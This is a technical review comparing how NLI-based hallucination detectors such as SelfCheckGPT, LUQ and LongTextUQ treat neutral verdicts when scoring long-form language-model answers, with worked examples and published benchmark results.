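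Bouchard and colleagues describe the versions with contrasted entailment as equivalent to Zhang and colleagues' methods. The scores for a single unit are equivalent, but Bouchard and colleagues' scheme scores only the original response, so it leaves out LUQ's average over the whole pool. The mean of their sentence scores is one minus SelfCheckGPT's passage score, apart from the choice of classifier. Bouchard and colleagues used Microsoft's deberta-large-mnli, while Manakul and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used versions of the newer DeBERTa-v3-large.

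### Same name, different calculation

Larger differences appear when other researchers reimplement a method. Studies of hallucination detectors often use different models, prompts and settings. To address this, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the same responses and labels for every detector. Its list of detectors has one entry for SelfCheckGPT, but its appendix describes two versions, one of which is "SelfCheckGPT-NLI."

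Li and colleagues' version does not use contrasted entailment. They compute the contradiction probability over all three classes, using the classifier roberta-large-mnli. Like Manakul and colleagues, they average it over the samples for each sentence, but they then score the response by its highest sentence score instead of the mean.

These formulas can give very different scores from the same classifier output. Suppose a two-sentence biography states that Solberg was a botanist and that she once lectured in Copenhagen. Two sampled responses both call her a botanist, and the classifier gives each one entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 for that sentence. One sample also mentions the lecture (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and the other leaves it out (0.01, 0.97, 0.02). The original SelfCheckGPT formula gives the biography a score of 0.18, mostly because of the sample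 that omits the lecture. Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.02. A detector that used one minus the mean entailment probability would give 0.30.

The benchmark labels a whole response as correct or hallucinated, and the highest sentence score suits these labels because one false sentence can be enough to make a response a hallucination. But the highest score also tends to rise with length, since a longer answer has more sentences that might score high. A poor result for this detector would therefore be weak evidence against contrasted entailment.

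LM-Polygraph's version of LUQ keeps the ratio and the average over all pairs of responses, but it compares whole responses without splitting them into sentences or claims, as noted in its documentation. This makes no difference for one-sentence answers, but for a biography the hypothesis becomes the entire text, and the method loses the splitting step that Zhang and colleagues introduced to make comparisons of long answers informative.

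The toolkit uqlm, which Bouchard and colleagues built, replaces the ratio with plain entailment probability by default. CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification (LUQ)* describes the method as "adapted from" Zhang and colleagues, but the formula it gives is the average of plain entailment probability. In the software, CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.longtext.LongTextUQ* also scores claims by entailment probability unless the user requests "contrasted_entailment", which gives the ratio. Someone can therefore follow the instructions for LUQ without computing LUQ's original formula. The default probably reflects the developers' own experiments, in which plain entailment did better on claims.

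The table lists what each detector computes. "All" means every response in the pool gets a score, and "original" means only the original response does.

| Detector | Score for one comparison | Unit | Responses scored | Score for a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | p_c / (p_e + p_c) | sentence | original | mean |
| LUQ | p_e / (p_e + p_c) | sentence | all | mean |
| LUQ-Atomic | p_e / (p_e + p_c) | claim | all | mean |
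| LUQ-Pair | highest p_e / (p_e + p_c) | sentence | all | mean |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI, Li and colleagues | p_c | sentence | original | highest |
| LUQ, LM-Polygraph | p_e / (p_e + p_c) | whole response | all | mean |
| LongTextUQ, default settings | p_e | claim | original | mean |

### What to check before comparing published numbers

A method's formula matters more than its name. If a paper gives only the name, the code usually shows whether the method leaves out the neutral class. A quick test is to give the classifier two unrelated texts and add its entailment and contradiction probabilities. The sum should be close to 0 if the neutral class is still included, and will be exactly 1 if it has been removed.

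Good results also have opposite signs in the two papers. Zhang and colleagues correlate uncertainty with accuracy, so their best results are close to −1. They print these correlations as percentages, such as −85.1 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Bouchard and colleagues correlate confidence with accuracy, so their best results are close to 1. A correlation of −0.6 in the first paper can therefore be as good as 0.6 in the second.

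Sampling settings affect the results even when the formulas match. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while the default in LongTextUQ is 1.0. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature for three models, LUQ's correlation with accuracy grew stronger as the temperature rose, up to a point, and then levelled off or weakened. The correlation was weaker at low temperatures because the samples were too alike to reveal much.

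Length limits can also affect the score, and they are easy to overlook. By default, CVS Health's LongTextUQ cuts off responses after 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 English words. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote 206 to 307 words on average, so a typical biography would fit but many longer ones would not. If a sample supports a claim only in its last paragraph, cutting that paragraph makes the sample neutral toward the claim, and the effect on the score depends on how the formula treats neutral samples.

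## When a sampled answer does not mention a claim, is that evidence against it?

An omission is usually some evidence against a claim, but how much depends on the claim. Omission from several answers in a row strongly suggests that the claim is made up if most of the model's answers would include such a fact, but means little if most would leave it out anyway. Contrasted entailment treats both cases the same way because it always drops the neutral probability.

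Classifiers can return neutral by mistake on long texts, but this paragraph assumes that the verdict is correct and the sampled response does not mention the claim. A correct neutral verdict means only that the premise leaves the hypothesis open. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of variation in human entailment labels, defines the class the same way. If a sampled biography leaves out Ingrid Solberg's lecture in Copenhagen, neutral is the correct verdict whether or not she gave the lecture. Whether the omission is evidence against the lecture depends on how likely the model would have been to leave it out if it were real, and the two texts given to the classifier don't provide that information.

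### True facts that most answers leave out

An open prompt doesn't specify which facts the answer should include. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, biographies averaged between 36 and 52 facts, depending on the model. A well-known person's life contains far more than that, so two accurate biographies may overlap only in part. Luo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Tell me about Einstein." One answer may focus on his academic work, another on his early career and a third on his personal life. Only one of those three answers might then support a true sentence about Einstein's marriage.

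Zhang and colleagues show three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman generated by the model Yi-34B-Chat. Two correctly mention that he played Thurgood Marshall in the film *Marshall*, and the third leaves it out. If the claim is scored by entailment probability, the omission would lower its score about as much as a contradiction would. This is the main reason to want a score that omissions don't affect.

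### Do neutral sentences affect accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues leave out the neutral class for a different reason. They say neutral sentences "generally do not impact the overall factuality" of a response. Luo and colleagues similarly describe such sentences as typically irrelevant information or chit-chat.

This is not a good reason, because a neutral verdict describes a pair of texts rather than a single sentence. Some sentences, such as "She led a remarkable life," are so vague that they would be neutral toward almost any biography. But "Solberg once lectured in Copenhagen" is neutral toward a sample that omits the lecture and entailed by a sample that includes it. It is also checkable, and it lowers the answer's FActScore if it is false. If ten of a biography's 50 claims were invented, its score would drop by 20 percentage points, even if no other sample mentioned any of the ten.

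One of the Boseman biographies adds two details about *Black Panther* that the other two omit. It correctly describes the film as the first superhero film nominated for the Academy Award for Best Picture, and incorrectly describes Boseman as an executive producer. A perfect classifier would return neutral for both claims against both of the other biographies, even though the false one makes the biography less accurate. One limit of counting silence against a claim is that it would penalize the true detail as much as the false one.

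Zhang and colleagues' reason for ignoring neutral also conflicts with their reason for measuring entailment instead of contradiction. They measured entailment because they took irrelevant responses to indicate higher uncertainty. If they are right, a neutral verdict should lower a claim's score. Luo and colleagues object to discarding neutral on these grounds, writing that it "often signals epistemic uncertainty," meaning uncertainty from missing knowledge.

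### Uncertainty about what to say

A more careful argument for ignoring neutral comes from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), doesn't compare sampled answers. It uses the probabilities that the model gave to alternative words while writing a single answer. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in those probabilities:

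- **Claim type or order:** the model might give either a person's graduation year or their field of study next.
- **Surface form:** the model might write "art" or "painting" for the same thing.
- **The claim itself:** the model might name painting, acting or sculpture as the field of study.

Only uncertainty about the claim itself suggests a factual error, so CCP tries to remove the rest. For each word, it takes up to ten of the most probable candidates, puts each one in place of the original word, and uses an NLI classifier to compare the new text with the original. A candidate that entails the original has the same meaning. A candidate that contradicts it gives a different answer to the same question. A neutral candidate belongs to a different type of claim, and CCP drops it:

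CCP = probability of entailing candidates / probability of entailing and contradicting candidates

Suppose a model has written "Ingrid Solberg was born in 1871," and these were the candidates after "born in." The probabilities are invented.

| Candidate | Probability | Verdict against "1871" |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 0.30 | entailment |
| 1874 | 0.10 | contradiction |
| Bergen | 0.50 | neutral |
| Norway | 0.10 | neutral |

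The year 1871 had a probability of 0.30, mostly because the model might have given a place instead. All the years together had a probability of 0.40, so the CCP of 1871 is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Confidence in a whole claim is the product of the CCP values of its words, where function words such as "in" count as 1.

Fadeeva and colleagues write that differences in the order or type of claims, and missing claims, "do not make produced text less factual." Leaving Solberg's lecture out of a biography does not make that biography less accurate. But if another answer from the same model mentions the lecture, the omission can be evidence about whether the lecture took place.

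The argument also works better for single words than for whole answers. A model that writes "Bergen" after "born in" can still give the year in the next sentence, so a neutral candidate often reflects only the order of the facts. That order can't explain why a finished answer never gives the year.

CCP also takes the type of claim as given. For the lecture, it measures how strongly the model favored "Copenhagen" after starting to write that Solberg lectured somewhere. If she never lectured, the fact that the model rarely mentions a lecture might be more useful evidence, but CCP excludes it as uncertainty about claim type.

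Even if the argument applied to whole answers, it would support a different formula from the average of separate ratios. CCP removes neutral candidates from both the numerator and the denominator of its ratio, so they have no weight. The closest equivalent for sampled answers is the pooled ratio, in which samples that don't mention the claim have almost no weight.

CCP performs well, but it is unclear how much of that comes from dropping neutral candidates. On English-language biographies of 100 famous people, its AUROC for claims ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across four models, against 0.54 to 0.64 for the best alternative on each model. Fadeeva and colleagues tested several changes to the method, including different classifiers and fewer candidates, but did not test keeping the neutral candidates. Part of the gain could come from merging synonyms, and the rule for function words alone added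 0.03 on one model.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared CCP with other methods that use a model's internal probabilities, on 16 models and in four languages. CCP performed best overall. The paper's own method, which also treats unrelated candidate words as harmless, came a close second. Ignoring neutral alternatives therefore seems workable at the level of words, where the model may still state the missing fact later.

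### Details that never come back

One reason to count an omission as evidence against a claim is that invented details change from one sampled answer to the next. When a question has only one right answer, such as a birth year, different inventions contradict each other. But a person can have many awards, jobs or films. If two samples invent different awards, both could be true, so the correct verdict is neutral. The award's absence from other samples may then be the only sign that the model made it up.

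Three biographies of the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen, which Zhang and colleagues also print, contain both kinds of error. Haagensen is Danish in one and Brazilian in the other two, a contradiction that a classifier can find. One of those two also includes the false claim that Haagensen hosted the Brazilian *Big Brother*, a show that neither of the other biographies mentions. The entailment probability for this claim would be close to 0, as it should be, but the non-contradiction probability would be close to 1.

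Some methods count a claim's absence from a sampled answer against it by design. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) defines a claim's self-consistency as the share of sampled responses that entail it, so a response that doesn't mention the claim lowers the score as much as one that contradicts it. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) groups matching facts from many answers and discards every group below a minimum size before composing a final answer.

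In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) measured how often true and false claims recur in sampled answers. They started with 338 biographies written by two older OpenAI models, in which people had already checked the claims, and sampled 20 more answers to each prompt. The table shows the average share of those answers that supported a claim.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
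| InstructGPT | 56% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 28% |

False claims recurred much less often. But the figures don't separate answers that didn't mention a claim from answers that contradicted it. Some labels were also wrong. Cheng and colleagues rechecked the tenth of claims labelled false that had the most support, and found that 80 of 171 for InstructGPT and 92 of 129 for ChatGPT were true. Claims that really were false therefore probably recurred even less often than the table suggests.

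Support for true claims varied more than support for false ones. Many true claims had little support, and Cheng and colleagues warn that claims with low scores "may still be true."

People who compare answers by hand also disagree about how to treat a missing claim. Before building their system, Cheng and colleagues watched five people check answers against further samples. One rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, even without finding a contradiction, which resembles entailment probability. Another rejected any contradicted claim but tolerated its absence from some samples, which is closer to non-contradiction. Two others were inclined to trust a claim if they found more support than contradiction, which corresponds to a pooled ratio above one half.

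### How much a silent sample should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much silence should matter. The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each silent sample multiplies those odds by

(1 − a) / (1 − b)

where a is the share of samples that would mention the fact if it were true, and b is the share that would mention it if it were invented.

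The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose each sample either states a claim or leaves it out, and an invented detail appears in 10% of samples. The last row starts from a 72% chance that the claim is true, which is the share of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biography claims that passed grading by Bouchard and colleagues.

| | Prominent fact | Minor fact |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that mention it if true | 60% | 15% |
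| Factor for one silent sample | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94 |
| Factor for five silent samples | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Chance of truth after five silent samples | 4% | 66% |

Five samples that omit the claim almost rule out the prominent fact but barely affect the minor one. Ignoring omissions is exactly right only when the factor is 1, meaning that samples leave out true and invented details equally often. Omissions could even count slightly in a claim's favor. If a true fact were so obscure that only 5% of samples mentioned it, five omissions would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.3.

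Mentions also count for more when a fact is prominent. One mention multiplies the odds by 6 for the prominent fact and by 1.5 for the minor one. If one of five samples states the claim and the other four are silent, the combined factor is 0.23 for the prominent fact and 1.2 for the minor one. The four silences outweigh the mention for the prominent fact because most samples should have included it.

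Most biographies of a dead botanist would include the year of death, but not necessarily a particular lecture. Omitting Solberg's death year should therefore be stronger evidence against a claim than omitting her lecture in Copenhagen. However, the classifier could return the same three probabilities for both omissions, and a formula based only on those probabilities would then treat them the same. A checker would also need an estimate of how often biographies include each kind of fact, and the prompt can inform that estimate. Zhang and colleagues asked explicitly for education, career milestones and notable awards, so omitting a person's university from an answer to their prompt would be stronger evidence than omitting it after "Tell me a bio."

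Multiplying the factors assumes that the samples are independent once we know whether the claim is true, so that one silent sample doesn't change the chance that the next will be silent. This assumption is reasonable for a single fact with a known rate of mention, because the model draws each answer separately. It fails when the checker doesn't know whether the fact is prominent or minor, because each silent sample makes it more likely that the fact, if true, is minor.

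Suppose that half of true facts are prominent and half are minor, with the same mention rates as before. The average rate is 37.5%. If every true fact had that rate, five samples that omit a claim would multiply the odds that it is true by 0.16. The correct factor is 0.38. The first omission multiplies the odds by 0.69, but a sixth would multiply them by 0.93. By then the claim, if true, is almost certainly minor, so further omissions are only weak evidence against it.

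### When the premise is a source document

A neutral verdict means something different when the premise is a document the answer is supposed to be based on. Suppose a model summarizes a museum catalogue and adds that Solberg lectured in Copenhagen. If the catalogue doesn't mention the lecture, the summary contains an unsupported claim, even if she did give the lecture. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source clearly supports it, and as unsupported otherwise.

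Contrasted entailment is a poor fit for checking whether a document supports a claim. The added claim could score 0.67, as it did earlier against one of the samples that didn't mention it, although the catalogue gives it almost no support. The entailment probability would be 0.02, which reflects how little the catalogue supports the claim.

An unsupported claim may still be true, though, and graders differ in how they treat it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, uses a separate verdict of "insufficient" for claims that the evidence doesn't address. Its instructions forbid the grader from marking such claims as refuted, because a grader without that rule tends to mistake missing evidence for contradiction and so mark too many claims as false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes one grading prompt that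 counts any claim the reference answer doesn't support as a hallucination, and another that requires a contradiction or a specific detail that is verifiably false.

A claim's absence from a document shows that the claim is false only if the document is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) says that language models answering questions from evidence should give a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and should answer "unknown" when it is partial or sampled. For example, a complete list of Nobel laureates can show that Solberg never won the prize. If five short biographies of Solberg don't mention the prize, a win may be very unlikely, but it is still possible.

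A Wikipedia article and a model's sampled answers both tend to favor prominent facts, so a minor true fact may be missing from all of them. A grader that relies on the article then marks the fact as unsupported. If a detector lowered the fact's score because the samples didn't mention it, the test counts this as catching an error. Tests that use these labels probably make a claim's absence from the samples look like stronger evidence of falsehood than it is.

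## What happens when the classifier wrongly returns neutral on a long text?

A sampled response can state a claim clearly and still get a neutral verdict, because the usual classifiers were trained on short texts and miss things in long ones. The claim's entailment probability then falls, as if the response had left the claim out. Removing the neutral class can correct the error if the classifier still gave entailment a slightly higher probability than contradiction, but it can also make a meaningless difference between the two look like support.

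### Why long texts cause errors

Zhang and colleagues chose a classifier trained on MNLI because its examples pair a short hypothesis with a longer premise, as their own comparisons do. But MNLI premises average 22 words, according to *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020), while the sampled biographies that Zhang and colleagues used as premises averaged more than 200.

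Mishra and colleagues found that the accuracy of a classifier trained on MNLI fell sharply once premises passed about 150 words in reading-comprehension tests, or 200 words when it checked summaries against news articles. On one set of summaries, its balanced accuracy was 51.9% when given whole articles and 69.9% when given one sentence at a time. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to correct and incorrect summaries, so guessing scores 50%.) The same kind of model trained on exam passages, which averaged 271 words, reached 86.6% on whole articles.

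A year later, *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cut news articles into pieces of different sizes. It compared each summary sentence with every piece, kept the highest entailment probability for each sentence, and averaged these over the summary. The table shows balanced accuracy across six datasets.

| Premise | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
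| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

When trained on MNLI alone, the classifier needed short premises. Adding VitaminC, which includes pairs of similar texts with opposite verdicts on the same claim, made premise length almost irrelevant. VitaminC's premises are also short, averaging 43 tokens against 28 for MNLI, according to *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A classifier can therefore learn to handle long texts without being trained on them.

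Many classifiers also have an input limit, typically 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off any text beyond it. If the removed text contained the support for a claim, no scoring formula can recover it. A 300-word biography is roughly 400 tokens, so the limit matters more for longer answers. The classifier that Schuster and colleagues trained on five datasets handled short hypotheses well until the premise passed about 400 tokens, when its performance dropped sharply.

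Sentences that contain several facts cause a different problem. The original biography of Ingrid Solberg contains the sentence "She came from Bergen and died in 1932." One sampled response mentions Bergen but not her death. Neutral is the right verdict on the whole sentence, but it doesn't show that the response supports half of the sentence. Schuster and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the length of the hypothesis, and suspect that longer hypotheses are harder because they contain more claims.

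Training data can also bias the classifier. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that in SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. A classifier could learn to return neutral for long sentences regardless of their content. The pattern is weaker in MNLI. Scoring short claims instead of sentences should reduce both problems.

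A classifier can also wrongly return entailment on a long text. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary. When they compared individual sentences, no sentence in the article had a probability above 0.04 of entailing the summary's last sentence. Removing the neutral class can't correct this kind of mistake, because entailment already has the highest probability.

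These experiments show that classifiers miss support in long texts, but they measure accuracy, not how much of the lost probability moves to neutral. Mishra and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into one class, so their results can't separate the two.

### Recovering a weak signal

Suppose a sampled response states a claim near its end, but the classifier returns 0.08 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. The entailment probability of 0.08 makes the claim look unsupported. Contrasted entailment is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80, which is much closer to the correct value of 1.

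Leaving out the neutral class works best if a long premise raises only the neutral logit, because contrasted entailment doesn't depend on that logit. If the extra text also narrows the gap between the entailment and contradiction logits, some of the signal is lost and this can't recover it.

Contrasted entailment can also reveal a contradiction that the classifier has labelled neutral. If the probabilities are 0.02 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.08 for contradiction, contrasted entailment is only 0.20, while non-contradiction is still 0.92. Luo and colleagues expect such errors in medical and legal texts, where a general-purpose classifier may lack the knowledge needed to distinguish a contradiction from an unrelated addition.

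The recovered signal can be misleading when the sentence being checked contains several facts. A slight lean toward entailment may come entirely from the part that the sample supports. A score of 0.80 would then make Solberg's death year look well supported only because the sample mentioned Bergen.

### Amplifying noise

Suppose the classifier returns 0.002 for entailment, 0.997 for neutral and 0.001 for contradiction. Contrasted entailment is then 0.67, which looks like moderate support but rests on a difference of 0.001 between two tiny probabilities.

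Both effects can appear in one comparison. Suppose all five sampled responses state a true claim, but the classifier detects it only weakly and returns probabilities of 0.08 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction each time. Another claim is made up. One sample repeats it, and the classifier returns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, in the same order. The other four samples don't mention it, and the classifier returns 0.002, 0.997 and 0.001 for each.

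| Mean score | True claim | Made-up claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Contrasted entailment | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

Only contrasted entailment ranks the true claim higher. But if the silent samples had an entailment probability of 0.004 instead of 0.002, the made-up claim would score 0.84 and the order would reverse.

### A test on long documents

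Schuster and colleagues compared versions of all three scores on DocNLI, a collection of mostly long text pairs labelled "entail" or "not entail." They predicted entailment whenever a score passed 0.5. Precision is the share of those predictions that were right, and recall is the share of true entailments found.

| Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability | 0.220 | 0.800 |
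| Contrasted entailment | 0.193 | 0.949 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.182 | 0.969 |

Recall had to rise down the table because the three scores always increase in that order. The number of false entailments added is more informative. Removing the neutral class found about three quarters of the entailments that entailment probability had missed, but added seven or eight false ones for each one it found.

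This is less bad than it sounds, because true entailments were rare. Random guessing had an F1 of 0.199, which implies that only about 12% of the pairs were entailments. If so, of the pairs that entailment probability had rejected, removing the neutral class let through about 27% of the non-entailing ones and 75% of the entailing ones. The small probabilities given to entailment and contradiction therefore carried some information, since otherwise the two shares would have been equal.

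With thresholds tuned on 500 labelled examples, entailment probability and contrasted entailment performed almost equally, with F1 scores of 0.408 and 0.397. The test differs from claim checking in that its hypotheses averaged 99 tokens and its labels favored entailment probability by treating neutral and contradiction alike.

### How common and how confident neutral verdicts are

How neutral verdicts are treated matters because they are common. Luo and colleagues found that 40–70% of generated sentences were judged neutral in their tests on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics. For the biography sentences judged neutral, the classifier gave that label an average probability above 0.95.

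The measurements suggest that many real comparisons fall in the range where contrasted entailment is sensitive to small errors. When the neutral probability is 0.95 and the rest is split evenly between entailment and contradiction, moving 0.01 from neutral to entailment raises the score from 0.50 to 0.58.

The figures don't show how many neutral verdicts were wrong. Some samples must have left the claim out, and others may have stated it in a way that the classifier missed. Luo and colleagues report that in roughly 30–50% of the neutral cases, the mean entailment and contradiction probabilities differed by more than 0.1. This suggests a recoverable signal, but the difference could also come from averaging over four other responses. If one response clearly supported a sentence and the other three didn't address it, the result would also be a neutral verdict with a large difference.

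The direction of the comparison is also unclear. Luo and colleagues call the sentence being checked the premise and the other response the hypothesis, the reverse of unit-response scoring. If their software does the same, a high share of neutral verdicts would be expected, because one sentence rarely entails a long passage. But they may only have swapped the names, because they also describe support in the other response as enough to "entail the premise."

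### Why taking the maximum makes it worse

Matched-sentence scoring gives the classifier the short premises it handles best, but keeping the highest ratio can make an irrelevant sentence look like support. Such a sentence can score higher than a clear contradiction if its entailment probability is larger than its contradiction probability, though both probabilities are tiny.

Take the sentence "She came from Bergen and died in 1932," and a sampled response that gives 1928 as the year of death. With invented probabilities, the comparisons are:

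| Sentence in the sampled response | p_e, p_n, p_c | Entailment probability | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ingrid Solberg was a Norwegian botanist." | 0.002, 0.997, 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| "She came from Bergen and died in 1928." | 0.010, 0.020, 0.970 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest | | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The classifier found the contradiction with near certainty, but taking the maximum discarded that result. With plain entailment probability, the irrelevant sentence does no harm because its score is close to zero. This is an inference from the formula, not a measurement, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LUQ-Pair, which uses this maximum, did slightly better than LUQ, so the benefit of shorter premises can outweigh the harm from taking the maximum.

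The order of the steps also affects the score. Luo and colleagues' text describes selecting the chunk with the highest entailment probability and then removing the neutral class, but their equation removes the neutral class for every chunk and then takes the highest ratio. For the two sentences above, the method in the text gives 0.01 and the equation gives 0.67. Selecting by entailment probability preserves the clear contradiction in this example, but it doesn't help if every chunk is irrelevant, because the selected chunk's ratio is still mostly noise.

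Schuster and colleagues searched a contract for evidence about the statement "Confidential Information shall only include technical information," and the passage with the highest entailment probability was the irrelevant fragment "You the subject-matter expert." To guard against such matches, their method returns neutral unless the highest entailment or contradiction probability exceeds 0.5. Contrasted entailment has no such minimum, so even a tiny entailment probability can produce a high score.

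A maximum can be unreliable even without rescaling. Laban and colleagues warn that the maximum is very sensitive to outliers, and built a second detector that learns from the whole distribution of entailment probabilities. The second detector raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

### What stronger classifiers change

Luo and colleagues tried five classifiers with their method, which uses contrasted entailment but skips some neutral sentences and splits others into claims. The table shows the correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy, where −1 is best.

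| Classifier | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | −0.632 | −0.328 |
| BART-large | −0.668 | −0.345 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.685 | −0.358 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | −0.708 | −0.370 |
| GPT-5 | −0.735 | −0.405 |

On biographies, replacing DeBERTa-base with DeBERTa-v3-large improved the correlation by 0.076. Replacing DeBERTa-v3-large with GPT-5, a far larger general-purpose model, improved it by only a further 0.027. Because the method handles many neutral sentences separately, these results don't show how much a better classifier would help contrasted entailment alone.

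In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer weakness in DeBERTa. Their detector links each claim to the sampled responses that support it and estimates uncertainty from the pattern of links. They report that, on long answers by Gemini-3-Flash, DeBERTa performed poorly at finding the links, and GPT-5 did not do notably better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

The two results may differ because the methods use the classifier differently. Luo and colleagues divide long responses into chunks and average the scores, so a weak signal can still contribute. Zhao and colleagues need a yes or no for every link, so if the classifier gives an entailment probability of 0.08 to a claim that the response states, the link is likely to be missing.

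Zhao and colleagues ask GPT-5-mini for a yes or no answer on whether the response supports the claim. The answer is "no" both when the response contradicts the claim and when it doesn't address it, so there is no separate neutral class to remove, and the answer works like an entailment probability rounded to 0 or 1. Performance also depends on more than the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in both cases, AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 for Zhao and colleagues' detector and 0.61 to 0.65 for their version of SelfCheckGPT.

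As classifiers improve, there is less reason to remove the neutral class to correct their mistakes. With fewer errors on long texts, a larger share of neutral verdicts will come from samples that really don't address the claim. If a better classifier gives neutral a probability close to 1 for those samples, very little is left for entailment and contradiction, so the ratio between them could become even less reliable.

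## Does it separate true claims from false ones better than the other two scores?

In a direct comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, contrasted entailment separated true claims from false ones better than non-contradiction but slightly worse than plain entailment probability. The ranking was the same for all five language models and both sets of prompts. Entailment probability's lead is small, and part of it may come from how the claims were graded.

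### How the comparison worked

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models on two sets of prompts, 500 on biography and 400 on science and geography, for a total of ten settings. The models were Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Each model wrote an original response and ten sampled responses to every prompt. Gemini-2.5-Flash then split the original responses into claims and graded each claim against the Wikipedia article on the subject.

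All three scores use probabilities from the same classifier, Microsoft's deberta-large-mnli, so they differ only in how they treat neutral. The classifier takes around 2.5 hours to process a whole set of prompts on a single NVIDIA T4 graphics card, whichever score is then calculated.

The claim extraction seems reliable. Two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses. They found one claim that misstated the response, 13 that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text, and three facts that the extraction missed.

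### Claims

The table shows the AUROC for claims, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Model and prompts | Entailment probability | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
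| **Science and geography** | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Entailment probability beat contrasted entailment by 0.023 on average, and contrasted entailment beat non-contradiction by 0.039.

We would expect this order if sampled responses leave out made-up details more often than true ones. The three scores can differ much only when the neutral probability is large. Luo and colleagues found that when their classifier predicted contradiction on biographies, it gave that class an average probability above 0.95. At a contradiction probability of 0.95, all three scores are 0.05 or lower. The gaps in the table therefore probably come almost entirely from samples classified as neutral.

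The gaps between the scores are smaller on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is the share of true claims among those above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, so guessing would get the overall share of true claims. For GPT-4o's biographies, guessing would get 0.79, while entailment probability got 0.90, contrasted entailment 0.88 and non-contradiction 0.86. On science and geography, entailment probability led contrasted entailment by only 0.01 for every model.

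The choice of formula matters less than having a few samples. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one sampled response to three raised the AUROC for claims by about 0.05 to 0.07. Scoring by non-contradiction can lose much of the benefit of sampling. The researchers also asked each model to rate how likely each claim was to be correct, on a six-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". GPT-4o's ratings had an AUROC of 0.61 on biographies and 0.63 on science and geography, about the same as non-contradiction with ten samples.

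For Llama-4-Maverick, entailment probability and contrasted entailment were almost tied, and Bouchard and colleagues don't explain why. Across the sampled biographies, Llama-4-Maverick produced 2.8 times as many distinct claims as its original responses contained, and the other four models produced 2.6 to 3.2 times as many. These figures don't support one possible explanation, that Llama-4-Maverick's samples vary less and so fewer of them leave a claim out.

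Chance probably doesn't explain the larger gaps, such as 0.04, but it could explain a gap of 0.01. Llama-4-Maverick's biographies alone contained almost 8,000 graded claims. If these were independent, the standard error of an AUROC would be about 0.005, but claims from the same biography aren't independent, so the real figure is higher. The agreement among the ten settings is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten used the same classifier and grader, and a flaw in either would affect them all.

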